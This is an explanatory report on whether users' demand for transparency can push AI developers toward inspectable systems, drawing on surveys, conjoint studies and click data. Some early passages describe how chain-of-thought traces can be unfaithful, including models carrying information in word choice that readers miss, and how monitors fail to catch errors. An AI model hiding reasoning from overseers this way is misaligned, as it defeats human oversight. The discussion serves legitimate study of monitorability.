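# Can user demand for transparency push AI developers toward more inspectable systems?

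## What would it mean for users to push developers toward inspectable systems?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Most people encounter one through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. They see its answer but mostly can't see how the model reached it, what evidence supports it or how often similar answers are wrong. An AI system is inspectable if outsiders can examine and check its workings, evidence or limits, as well as read its answers.

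Governments can require developers to build inspectable systems, or at least to publish more about the systems they build. Users might achieve the same result without regulation by choosing products that reveal more and complaining when a product reveals too little. Whether this is plausible depends first on what users are asking for, because people use "transparency" to mean at least four different things.

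### Four things people call transparency

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. She mentions her mild kidney disease. The chatbot tells her to avoid ibuprofen and try paracetamol. What could she check?

She will notice features in the answer itself, such as visible reasoning, a link to a source, or an admission of doubt. Many current models write step-by-step text before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. If she could read it, she could see whether the model had taken her kidneys into account or reasoned as though she were healthy.

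Large developers, though, generally provide a reasoning summary, a shortened account that a second model usually writes, instead of the trace itself. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for programmers, calls these "thought summaries." OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide, says programmers can request a summary but cannot see the trace, although OpenAI charges for both the hidden text and the visible answer. In one sample response in that guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) are reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, and the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless the programmer requests a summary.

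Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an outsider can see by its distance from the model's computation. Internal activity is closest, followed by the raw trace, a summary or filtered version, and finally the explanation on the user's screen. They argue that a summariser may cut the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look tidier than it was. If the model wavered over the kidney disease, the patient might never know. Li and colleagues did not test this claim about summaries, since their experiments used only raw traces and internal activity.

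Even the raw trace can mislead. Faithfulness is how far a displayed reason or trace reflects what produced the answer, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a trace can lack it. The model may settle on an answer early and then compose plausible reasons for it, so that the patient reads a sensible paragraph about kidneys that had no part in the advice. It may need to write the steps to compute the answer, even though the words do not correspond to the computation. Or it may carry information in word choice or word order that no ordinary reader would spot.

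Monitorability is a separate property, meaning how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its trace. In a related test, Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade security analyses by another model, DeepSeek-14B. The jury was given the computer code, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer. It picked the right grade in 42% of 59 cases, while a rule that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%. It also unanimously passed an analysis based on a mistake about how the C programming language measures the length of a text, which both human reviewers caught. The sample is small, and on the simpler question of whether an analysis was correct, the jury did slightly better than the rule, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, a patient reading a trace about her kidneys would probably be in a worse position to spot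 mistakes than the jury, because she wouldn't have the correct answer to check against.

Citations raise a similar problem that is easier to see. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) describes a chatbot that cites an agency's "official notice" for an application deadline. The phrase suggests evidence but doesn't provide any. A link lets the user read the notice, but the notice may not support the claim. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the patient only that "doctors advise against it", link to the ibuprofen leaflet, or link to a leaflet that does warn people with kidney disease.

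Biswas and Lin found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of 368,644 recorded chatbot answers to which a user had replied, and written web addresses in 1.33%. The gap is wide, though some of it may come from the records, which do not always preserve the sources that users saw on screen. Another limitation is that Biswas and Lin identified the appeals to authority by matching word patterns.

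The remaining feature is stated uncertainty. A model can indicate, in words or as a number, that its answer may be wrong, or it can decline to answer. This could prompt the patient to ask a pharmacist at the right moment, but it helps only if the model is wrong more often when it expresses uncertainty.

The patient herself would hardly use access to the model, but hospitals and researchers could. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and examine. A hospital could ask such a model the ibuprofen question a thousand times, varying the patient's age and kidney function, to see when the advice changes. Researchers can also use interpretability tools to examine the activity inside the model. Li and colleagues suppressed one pattern of activity in DeepSeek-14B that they had linked to spotting security flaws. The model's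 verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence about one pattern, but nobody outside the company could run such a test on a model available only through a paid service.

A developer can make some of its products more inspectable than others. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks firms that host gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, to return the raw chain of thought unless a programmer opts out. OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer the raw chain of thought.

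Companies can disclose facts that testing a model can't reveal, such as what data went into it, what tests the developer ran, and what has gone wrong since release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 such items. The average was about 40, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the items in between, which may explain part of the fall. Some of the fall does reflect reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

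No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reports, which matters directly to the patient. If a developer advertises a high score on a medical exam, she cannot find out whether the questions were in the model's training data. Open weights do not solve this problem. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential publishers of open-weight models, averaged only 30 on the index.

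Developers can also give outside assessors access to material the public does not see. The non-profit evaluator METR read raw traces from several developers under agreed terms, and Davies and Bearman want more arrangements like this. They would limit raw traces to qualified third parties, because rivals could train on published traces and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Patients rely on something similar when they take a medicine, since a regulator has seen trial data that they have not. Outside assessment gives users a reason to trust a product even though they can check very little themselves. How good that reason is depends on the assessor's independence and on what the developer allowed the assessor to see and publish.

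Ordinary users deal directly with only one of these four kinds of transparency, the features in the answer. The other three reach them through hospitals, researchers, journalists and auditors. This is a problem for any theory that user pressure leads to inspectable systems, because a company can add a summary, links or a modest tone to an answer without making the system behind it easier to inspect.

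### Exit and voice

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described what people can do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A patient uses exit when she cancels her chatbot subscription and moves to a rival, and voice when she writes to the company to ask why it hides the chatbot's reasoning.

Users who explain their complaints give a developer information that cancellations don't. A customer may cancel over the price, the speed or the hidden reasoning, and the sales figures look the same in each case. OpenAI's o1 was the company's first model with a hidden trace. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison (2024) called the decision to hide the trace "a big step backwards" because people who build software on a model need to know how it handled their instructions.

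Voice, or complaining to the developer, takes effort. Hirschman at first treated exit, or leaving, as mostly effortless by comparison, which favours leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later return to the subject, he decided that he had underrated voice, partly because some people find the effort of complaining rewarding. People who write about software in public may be among them. Most chatbot users don't do this, so the complaints will probably come mainly from programmers, researchers and journalists.

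Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about teaching are the first to move their children from a declining state school to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have told it what to fix. Something similar could happen with AI if the users who badly want to read the raw trace move to open-weight models and the developer keeps the customers who never minded not seeing it. Exit also depends on the alternatives. If the main commercial rivals all show only summaries, a user who wants the trace has to use an open-weight model and accept whatever it does less well.

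### Five links between wanting and getting

For user demand to change what a developer builds, five things have to hold:

1. Users want the feature.
2. They can tell the real thing from an imitation.
3. They act on the difference, by switching, paying more or complaining.
4. The developer notices, and understands what they are objecting to.
5. The feature is worth more to the developer than it costs.

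The last condition is an inequality:

*added revenue > cost of display + cost of copying + cost of embarrassment*

Added revenue includes revenue from customers who would otherwise have left. The cost of display is the engineering, the computing and the delay. Anthropic, for example, notes that an answer starts to appear sooner when the service does not send the reasoning first. The cost of copying comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. A full trace gives a rival more to train on than an answer alone. Embarrassment comes from outsiders seeing something unflattering, such as a foolish or offensive line in a trace or a bad test result in a report.

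Some invented figures show how quickly demand can shrink. A chatbot has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and 6 million of them say they would like to read the raw trace. A quarter of those 6 million could tell a trace from a polished summary, and a tenth of that smaller group would cancel because they couldn't read the trace. The company would then lose 150,000 subscribers, or 1.5% of the total, and $36 million a year. If its exit survey wrongly recorded price as the reason for half of the cancellations, managers would attribute only $18 million of the loss to the missing trace. They would have to weigh that against the chance that publishing traces helps a competitor catch up a few months sooner, which could easily cost a leading developer more.

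Voice need not shrink in this way, since one well-placed critic can matter more than thousands of silent cancellations. It works mostly by embarrassing companies, so complaints about secrecy encourage openness, but criticism of what a company has admitted discourages it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier ones, and critics, including a US senator, criticized the company. OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. A rival might also decide from this episode to measure less, or to publish less of what it measures.

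The index scores are consistent with companies gaining little from openness beyond a modest level. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This is a guess about motives based on the scores, but we would expect the same pattern from the inequality if customers and journalists punish the worst performer and barely notice the best.

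The inequality is harder to satisfy when a developer can offer a summary instead of the raw trace. If most users are content with a summary, it earns nearly all of the added revenue and reveals much less to rivals. Releasing the raw trace is then worthwhile only if the extra revenue it brings over the summary, which may be close to zero, outweighs the harm from revealing more to rivals. So users' ability to tell evidence from an imitation of it largely determines which product the developer finds worth building. The following sections test the five links against the evidence, starting with what people say they want and whether they would pay for it.

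## Do people say they want transparent AI, and would they pay for it?

Most Americans have little faith in the companies that build and use AI. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 59% said they had "not too much" confidence or "none" in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", while 8% said they had "a great deal" or "quite a bit". These answers had barely changed since August 2024, yet use kept growing. In early 2025, 34% of adults told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT, and a year later 44% said they use it, although Pew changed the wording in between.

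Distrust may still keep some people from using chatbots. Among the half of adults who don't use them, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason. A developer that could show its answers were reliable might persuade some of them to start. But more non-users cited a lack of interest (60%) or worry about their personal information (54%), and two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

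### Agreeing costs nothing

Large majorities also want transparency when pollsters ask about it directly, but the questions usually aren't about inspectable systems. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether businesses "are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI", and about 76% said they were not (AI Directory, 2026). In an earlier Gallup poll of 5,835 adults (HR Dive), 57% said they would be less concerned if businesses were transparent about how they use AI (Bentley University, *Americans don't trust the way businesses use AI*). A bank could satisfy many of these people by announcing that a chatbot answers its customer-service line, without making the model behind it any easier to inspect.

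The widest survey of safeguards, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). In the full results, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (KPMG, 2025), people rated whether each of eight safeguards would make them "more willing to trust an AI system". On average, 83% agreed at least "somewhat". The right to keep one's data out of the system scored highest, at 86%. Assurance by an independent third party, the item closest to outside inspection, scored lowest, at 74%. The list did not include an explanation of the system's answers.

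People can tick "agree" for everything on such a list without paying more, waiting longer or accepting a weaker model. The patient who asked about ibuprofen could sensibly agree to all eight safeguards even if she would never use one. KPMG's figures do look like general approval. The eight scores are within 12 points of each other, and 84% of people said they would trust AI more if laws or policies governed its responsible use, although 83% weren't aware of any such laws or policies in their own country.

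Support for independent oversight looks weaker when people have to choose between safeguards. For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over what should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity's interest. Each person could pick three measures. The most popular were holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, compared with the 74% who approved of third-party assurance in KPMG's survey. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the size of the gap means little, but we would expect some drop when choosing one safeguard means giving up another.

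Public support for holding AI companies liable is some evidence against the idea that users will demand to see inside AI systems. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, its customers can be better protected without examining anything themselves. Consistent with this, KPMG's statistical model found that trust in AI was much more closely related to confidence in laws and institutions (a coefficient of 0.62) than to AI knowledge and training (0.11). These are correlations within a survey, and people who are generally trusting may trust both AI and institutions. Still, many people may prefer to have someone competent check AI for them than to check it themselves.

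Pollsters can also ask open questions that don't mention transparency. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked them, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and later whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Claude was also used to sort the replies into categories. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, and covered invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking. Neither the 13 main categories of concern nor the smaller ones that Anthropic listed included hidden reasoning or opaque systems.

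Some complaints about opacity may have been counted under unreliability or governance (14.7%), and existing Claude users talking to Claude don't represent the general public. But the pattern makes sense. People want correct answers, and they want evidence mostly because answers are sometimes wrong. Economists call this derived demand, where people value one thing because it helps them get another. Developers can therefore satisfy users either by making answers easier to check or by making errors rare enough that users stop wanting to check. The second approach can leave the model as closed as before.

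### Putting a price on an explanation

Choice-based conjoint analysis is a survey method that makes people give something up. A researcher describes products as bundles of features and asks each person to pick one. One AI assistant might explain its decisions and cost €8 a month, while another offers no explanation and costs €5. After many such choices, with the features shuffled each time, the researcher can estimate how much weight people put on each feature. In the simplest version:

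*value of an assistant = a × explanation − b × price + the value of its other features*

Here *explanation* is 1 if the assistant explains itself and 0 if it doesn't, *a* is the weight on explanation, and *b* is the weight on each extra euro. Willingness to pay, the highest extra price a person would accept for a feature, is the price rise that exactly cancels the feature's value:

*willingness to pay = a ÷ b*

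As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, so people would pay up to €3 a month for explanations. In the standard choice model, the share who pick assistant A over assistant B is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(value of B − value of A)). If the assistants differ only in explanations and cost the same, about 65% choose the one with explanations. If explanations add €3 a month, the split is even, and if they add €5, only about 40% choose them. A survey that asked only whether explanations matter could get the same enthusiastic answer at all three prices.

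König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) used this method in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, asking more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between personal AI assistants. Respondents valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to offset it. They hardly cared about energy efficiency.

A Japanese study seems to contradict the German result. Researchers at Osaka University asked 833 adults to choose between assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (Osaka University, 2024) reports that transparency had the greatest effect on people's choices, ahead of performance. A developer that relied on the German result would leave explanations out unless they were nearly free, but the Japanese result might lead it to build its advertising around them.

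The whole difference could come from how each team expressed its result. The Japanese team compared the effects of attributes, and the size of each effect depends on the range of options shown in the survey. For example, the invented people above would pay €3 for explanations. If the assistants in the survey cost between €5 and €7, price can change an assistant's value by at most 0.4 (two euros at 0.2 each), while an explanation changes it by 0.6, so transparency has the larger effect. If prices run from €5 to €15, price can change the value by 2.0 and has a much larger effect than transparency, even though people's tastes are the same. The German team reported how much money offsets the feature, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

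Ioku, who led the Japanese study, reached a conclusion similar to the German one. He told Osaka University that cost "remains a strong factor" and that transparency is still a secondary concern for many consumers. The two headline results don't show whether Japanese consumers care more about transparency than Germans do. A fair comparison would express both results as an amount of money per month, over the same range of prices.

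When people must pick one of two AI assistants, the results show which they prefer but not whether they would rather have neither, which matters for predicting exit. A planned US experiment, registered as *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, therefore adds a "None" option to each choice. It also includes only people who have used AI assistants or are interested in them, which makes the sample more like the real market.

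In a 2021 draft of the German study, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable AI, and that regulation was needed instead. That goes a little further than their result, because small sums per person can add up. If a chatbot has 10 million subscribers who would pay an average of €1 a month for explanations, the feature is worth up to €120 million a year, and extending it to more subscribers costs fairly little. But the developer may not be able to collect that money. It would have to raise its price or attract customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and it can do neither if rivals offer explanations at no extra charge. People also might not pay the euro in practice, since respondents in a conjoint survey spend imaginary money, unlike shoppers who choose between labelled goods in a store.

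Evidence from financial advice is more encouraging. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) found that people would pay significantly more for an AI's investment advice when it came with a general account of the model or information about its performance than when it came with no explanation. Explanations of the particular factors behind the advice had a weaker, marginally significant effect. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so this ranking may not be real. If it is, people were paying for reasons to trust the adviser in general at least as much as for a way to check a given piece of advice.

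### The explanations people like

That distinction matters for what developers build, because an explanation can be pleasant to read without helping anyone check a decision. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (XAI means explainable AI), Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used conjoint analysis to compare explanations. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks, with final samples of 216 people in one study and 960 in another. Each person saw pairs of explanations for why an algorithm had shown someone an advertisement or decided on a loan.

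Some explanations ranked the factors that mattered most in the decision. Others were counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed it, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher." Researchers tend to like counterfactuals, partly because they tell people what to do next. But people judging approved loans clearly liked them least, since someone who has got a loan has little use for knowing what would have led to a refusal. For refused loans, the formats did about equally well.

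People generally preferred explanations that listed six factors to those that listed three. For loan decisions, they also preferred specific facts to broad categories, and this preference was stronger among people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning. For advertisements, they preferred broad categories, such as visits to "sports websites" rather than visits to basketballnews.com. They also liked a list of reasons for showing the ad more than a list of reasons for and against.

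The popular explanation of an ad is therefore the vaguer and less complete one. Someone who suspected a mistake would need the name of the website, because she can remember whether she visited basketballnews.com but would find it hard to dispute an interest in sport. A developer that tested explanations only for popularity could easily choose ones that are harder to check. Ramon and colleagues asked participants to answer on behalf of a fictional consumer, which may have obscured the participants' own preferences. They also did not include a price or the option of no explanation, so the results show which explanations people preferred but not whether anyone would miss having one.

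Several of these studies predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The experiments on financial advice and on kinds of explanation date from 2021, as does the first version of the German study. The Japanese study, *Trade-offs in AI assistant choice* (Ioku, Song and Watamura, 2024), appeared two years after ChatGPT but gave Siri and Alexa as its examples of AI assistants. Before ChatGPT, few assistants explained themselves at all. Current chatbots will write a plausible explanation of nearly anything on request, but evidence that the explanation is true is scarce. None of these studies measured what people would pay for such evidence or for access to a reasoning trace.

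### Turning down a free explanation

In newer experiments, the economist Alex Chan had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake (*Preference for Explainable AI*, 2026). *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes the task. Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

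In his preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) told participants that if their response was drawn, their answers alone would decide the loans. According to Altiorem's summary of *Preference for explainable AI*, he paid one group a fixed bonus of 50 cents and the other $1 only if the loan was repaid. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Some explanations showed how much the borrower's race and gender had added to the estimated risk.

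The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, although both were free. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they became more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

To test whether they were just saving time or found explanations dull, Chan replaced race and gender in some versions with an irrelevant detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. It also shrank when he presented the explanation as purely financial. So the people with money at stake were mostly trying not to learn that the profitable choice relied on race or gender. When an explanation showed that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower,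 participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, even though the AI predicted that one of them would almost certainly default.

Other people disapproved of this ignorance. Chan let participants cut loan officers' bonuses at a small cost to themselves. On average, they deducted 13.3% of the earnings of officers who were paid for repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. People evidently value explanations when somebody else makes the decision. In lending, the bank buys the software but the rejected borrower would benefit most from an explanation, so a developer that responds to its paying customers may see little demand for one.

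How far this carries over to ordinary chatbot use depends on whether the user has something to avoid. The patient with a sore back has no reason to avoid learning whether a chatbot considered her kidneys, but a manager who uses AI to sort job applications might well prefer not to know how it did so. The bonuses in the experiment were also tiny. Larger ones might make it more tempting not to find out, although a real loan officer would also have to consider discrimination law and an employer's rules.

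The second experiment in Chan (2025), *Value of AI Explanations*, removed the moral conflict and tested whether people recognise a useful explanation when they can buy one. Chan planned for 1,000 participants, who had to predict whether a past borrower, whom the AI had labelled high risk, had repaid. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. In the bidding, a participant states the most she would pay, and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the explanation at that price, and otherwise she buys nothing. This method rewards honest bids, because bidding too low could lose her a purchase she wanted and bidding too high could make her overpay.

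The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, which usually meant that someone had lost a job. After the first round of bids, Chan gave every participant a free note saying the borrower had spent the gap in an accredited training programme. The note made the explanation more useful, because only the explanation would show whether the gap had caused the high-risk label. If it had, the AI had probably misjudged the borrower; otherwise, the note was irrelevant.

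For example, suppose that 90% of borrowers with the label default, and that the gap is the main factor half the time. Before the note arrives, a participant should predict default whatever the explanation names, and she will be right 90% of the time, so the explanation is worth nothing to her. Now suppose that a borrower who was training has a 30% chance of default if the gap caused the label, but a 90% chance if something else did. Without the explanation, the participant predicts default and is right 60% of the time. With it, she predicts repayment when it names the gap and default when it doesn't, and is right 80% of the time. If a correct answer earns $1, she should now bid up to 20 cents for the explanation.

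Chan's participants did the opposite, bidding 25.6% less after the note, as though the new fact had replaced the explanation. When Chan first gave people a short guide that worked through the two cases, their bids rose by 23.7%. Everyone bid before the note and again after it, so boredom by the second bid could explain some of the fall, but the people who had the guide bid in the same order and their bids rose. They might also have taken the guide as a hint that the researcher thought the explanation was worth buying. Even so, the two results suggest that people undervalue explanations at least partly because they don't see how to combine them with what they already know.

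Chatbot users are often in the position of those participants, because they have information about their own lives that isn't available to the model. Suppose the patient learns that her kidney disease was a laboratory error. The chatbot's advice to avoid ibuprofen may no longer apply if it was based on her kidneys, but it still stands if it was based on how ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. She now has more reason to ask how the chatbot reached its answer, but if she is like Chan's participants, she will be less inclined to pay to find out.

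## Do users read the reasoning and open the sources they are given?

Chan's participants had to bid for an explanation, but chatbot users usually get some evidence at no extra charge, because the links and the reasoning summary are already on the screen. Users only have to take the time to open the links and read the summary, and records of what people click and type suggest that most don't.

### Opening the sources

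In March 2025, 900 US adults let the Pew Research Center log the web pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview, the short AI-written summary that Google puts above many search results. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

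Pew may have underestimated the click rate. It recorded only the first three links in each summary, so a click on a fourth didn't count. It also ran the searches again in April to see which ones produced a summary, and some of those summaries may not have been there in March. But even if half of the pages counted as having a summary had none when people visited them, the rate on the rest would be only about 2%.

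Google said Pew's study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Google also said it had seen no significant drop in overall traffic to websites, but it gave no click rate, and total traffic could hold steady even if almost nobody opened a cited source. Pew's researchers have since tested whether the kind of search explains the result. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that people still clicked fewer results on pages with a summary after accounting for the query's length and form and each person's habits. That doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, or that 900 people's searches represent all of Google's traffic.

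A later experiment gives better evidence about cause. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, and people whose overview was hidden averaged 0.61. Searches that didn't trigger an overview showed no such difference.

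In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that clicks fell by 39.8% and that citations inside overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. If they meant clicks on pages with an overview, people clicked a citation in about 3 of every 100 such searches, and more often if they meant clicks across all searches. So Pew's 1% may be too low, but people still visit fewer websites when they get an answer that cites its sources than when they get a plain list of links.

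People who use ChatGPT rarely follow its links either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records of web browsing on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit from it in the ten months. A session can contain many messages, and in July 2025, the one month with good data on messages, only 1.3% of messages were followed by a visit.

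These figures include answers that had no links to open, because ChatGPT often replies without searching the web. The marketing-software company Semrush found that the share of sessions with search switched on varied between 15% and 66.3%, according to MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*. If users followed links only in those sessions, Shi and colleagues' 5.4% would become 8% at the high end of Semrush's range and 36% at the low end. The two datasets don't match closely enough to tell which is more accurate, but people who see links may open them considerably more often than the 5.4% figure suggests.

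However, people may click a link for reasons other than checking a claim. ChatGPT sends a larger share of its visitors to online tools and software than Google does, and those visitors may be going there to use the tools. Sessions led to an outside visit 13.6% of the time when people were also browsing websites for software developers, and 12.9% of the time when they were also browsing academic sites. Sessions in which people were also browsing general reference sites had one of the lowest rates.

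People's accounts of their habits roughly match the records. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. About the same share of US households in Shi and colleagues' data had done so at least once.

Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy may open few of its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. The sample was very small, and some of the questions, such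 as why leaves change colour in the fall, need little research.

Layout also affects how often users open sources. In an essay-writing experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants saw about 26 citations each. Those who had to expand a citation marker to read the source clicked about four markers on average, while participants with other layouts clicked about one. Some of this difference arose because the first group couldn't see the source material without clicking. A low click rate may partly mean that the layout already shows people as much as they want to know.

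Ignoring sources can also be sensible. Checking is worthwhile when

*chance the answer is wrong × harm that checking would prevent > cost of checking*

A patient who asks a chatbot which year ibuprofen went on sale has no reason to open a link, because a wrong answer would do almost no harm. If she asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her kidneys, even a 2% chance of a bad answer could justify five minutes of reading. None of these click records separates the two kinds of question well.

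### Reading the reasoning

There is much less public evidence on how many people read a model's reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on Google's forum for programmers, a Google employee wrote that the percentage of people who do or will read the model's thoughts in the Gemini app is "very small". The employee was defending Google's decision to replace the raw thoughts with summaries, while programmers were demanding the raw thoughts back. Google can see what its users open, so the claim is probably informed, but the employee gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether "very small" means 5% or 0.05%.

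Until recently, most chatbot users had little reasoning to read. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had just risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025). Before that rise, fewer than one in a hundred free users could have read any new reasoning on a typical day. The share who could is likely higher now.

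Small user studies suggest that people who see the reasoning often skim it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) introduced Hippo, an interface that shows the reasoning as a tree users can edit. One participant reported skimming the reasoning in the ordinary interface but spending more time on it in Hippo. Another read a lot of it but said that doing so "might not be practical" in every case. *ReTrace* (2025) tested visual displays of reasoning. Participants found raw traces demanding to check, but with the displays they could pick out redundant steps and judge whether the overall process was sound.

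Some of the neglect therefore comes from how the material is presented, and developers could reduce it. But a better display makes the text easier to read, and the text may still not reflect what produced the answer.

### Questioning the answer

Users can also question a chatbot's answer within the conversation, and they do this far more often than they open sources. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute. A language model classified the replies. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7% of those exchanges, the user either asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking")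 or disputed the answer ("challenging").

This can fit with a 1% click rate because typing "are you sure?" takes a few seconds, while opening a source means reading it. The question also goes back to the system that made the claim, so the user may get a second confident answer and no new evidence. Biswas and Lin counted only answers that got a reply, which leaves out anyone who read an answer and closed the window. Many conversations probably end that way.

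In the top tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Programmers can spot a bad answer without a source when the code doesn't run. Some of the questioning in technical help may therefore have come from failed attempts to use the answer, and would have happened even if the chatbot had shown no evidence.

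A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than one who had not. The gap became much smaller when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, so most of it came from differences between conversations. Prompting an ordinary user to question one answer may therefore do little to make her question the next.

Showing users more evidence had no clear effect on how much they scrutinized answers either. They checked and challenged answers containing a written link more often than comparable answers without one, but this may be because chatbots include links mostly when the subject is disputed. When the records preserved a reasoning trace, users challenged the answer more often in ShareChat but less often in WildChat.

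The records also don't show whether users clicked a link, searched elsewhere or asked a pharmacist. If the patient opened the ibuprofen leaflet, found that it supported the chatbot and went on to ask about paracetamol, Biswas and Lin would count her as accepting the answer without scrutiny. Good evidence could therefore lower the measured rate of scrutiny. Shi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on checking elsewhere, from 1,008 households they followed as they took up ChatGPT. Relative to households that hadn't yet taken it up, their use of search engines rose for about four weeks and had fallen by about 39% some months later. Some of the early searches may have been checks on ChatGPT's answers. But if people had kept checking most answers this way, we would expect their searches to have fallen less.

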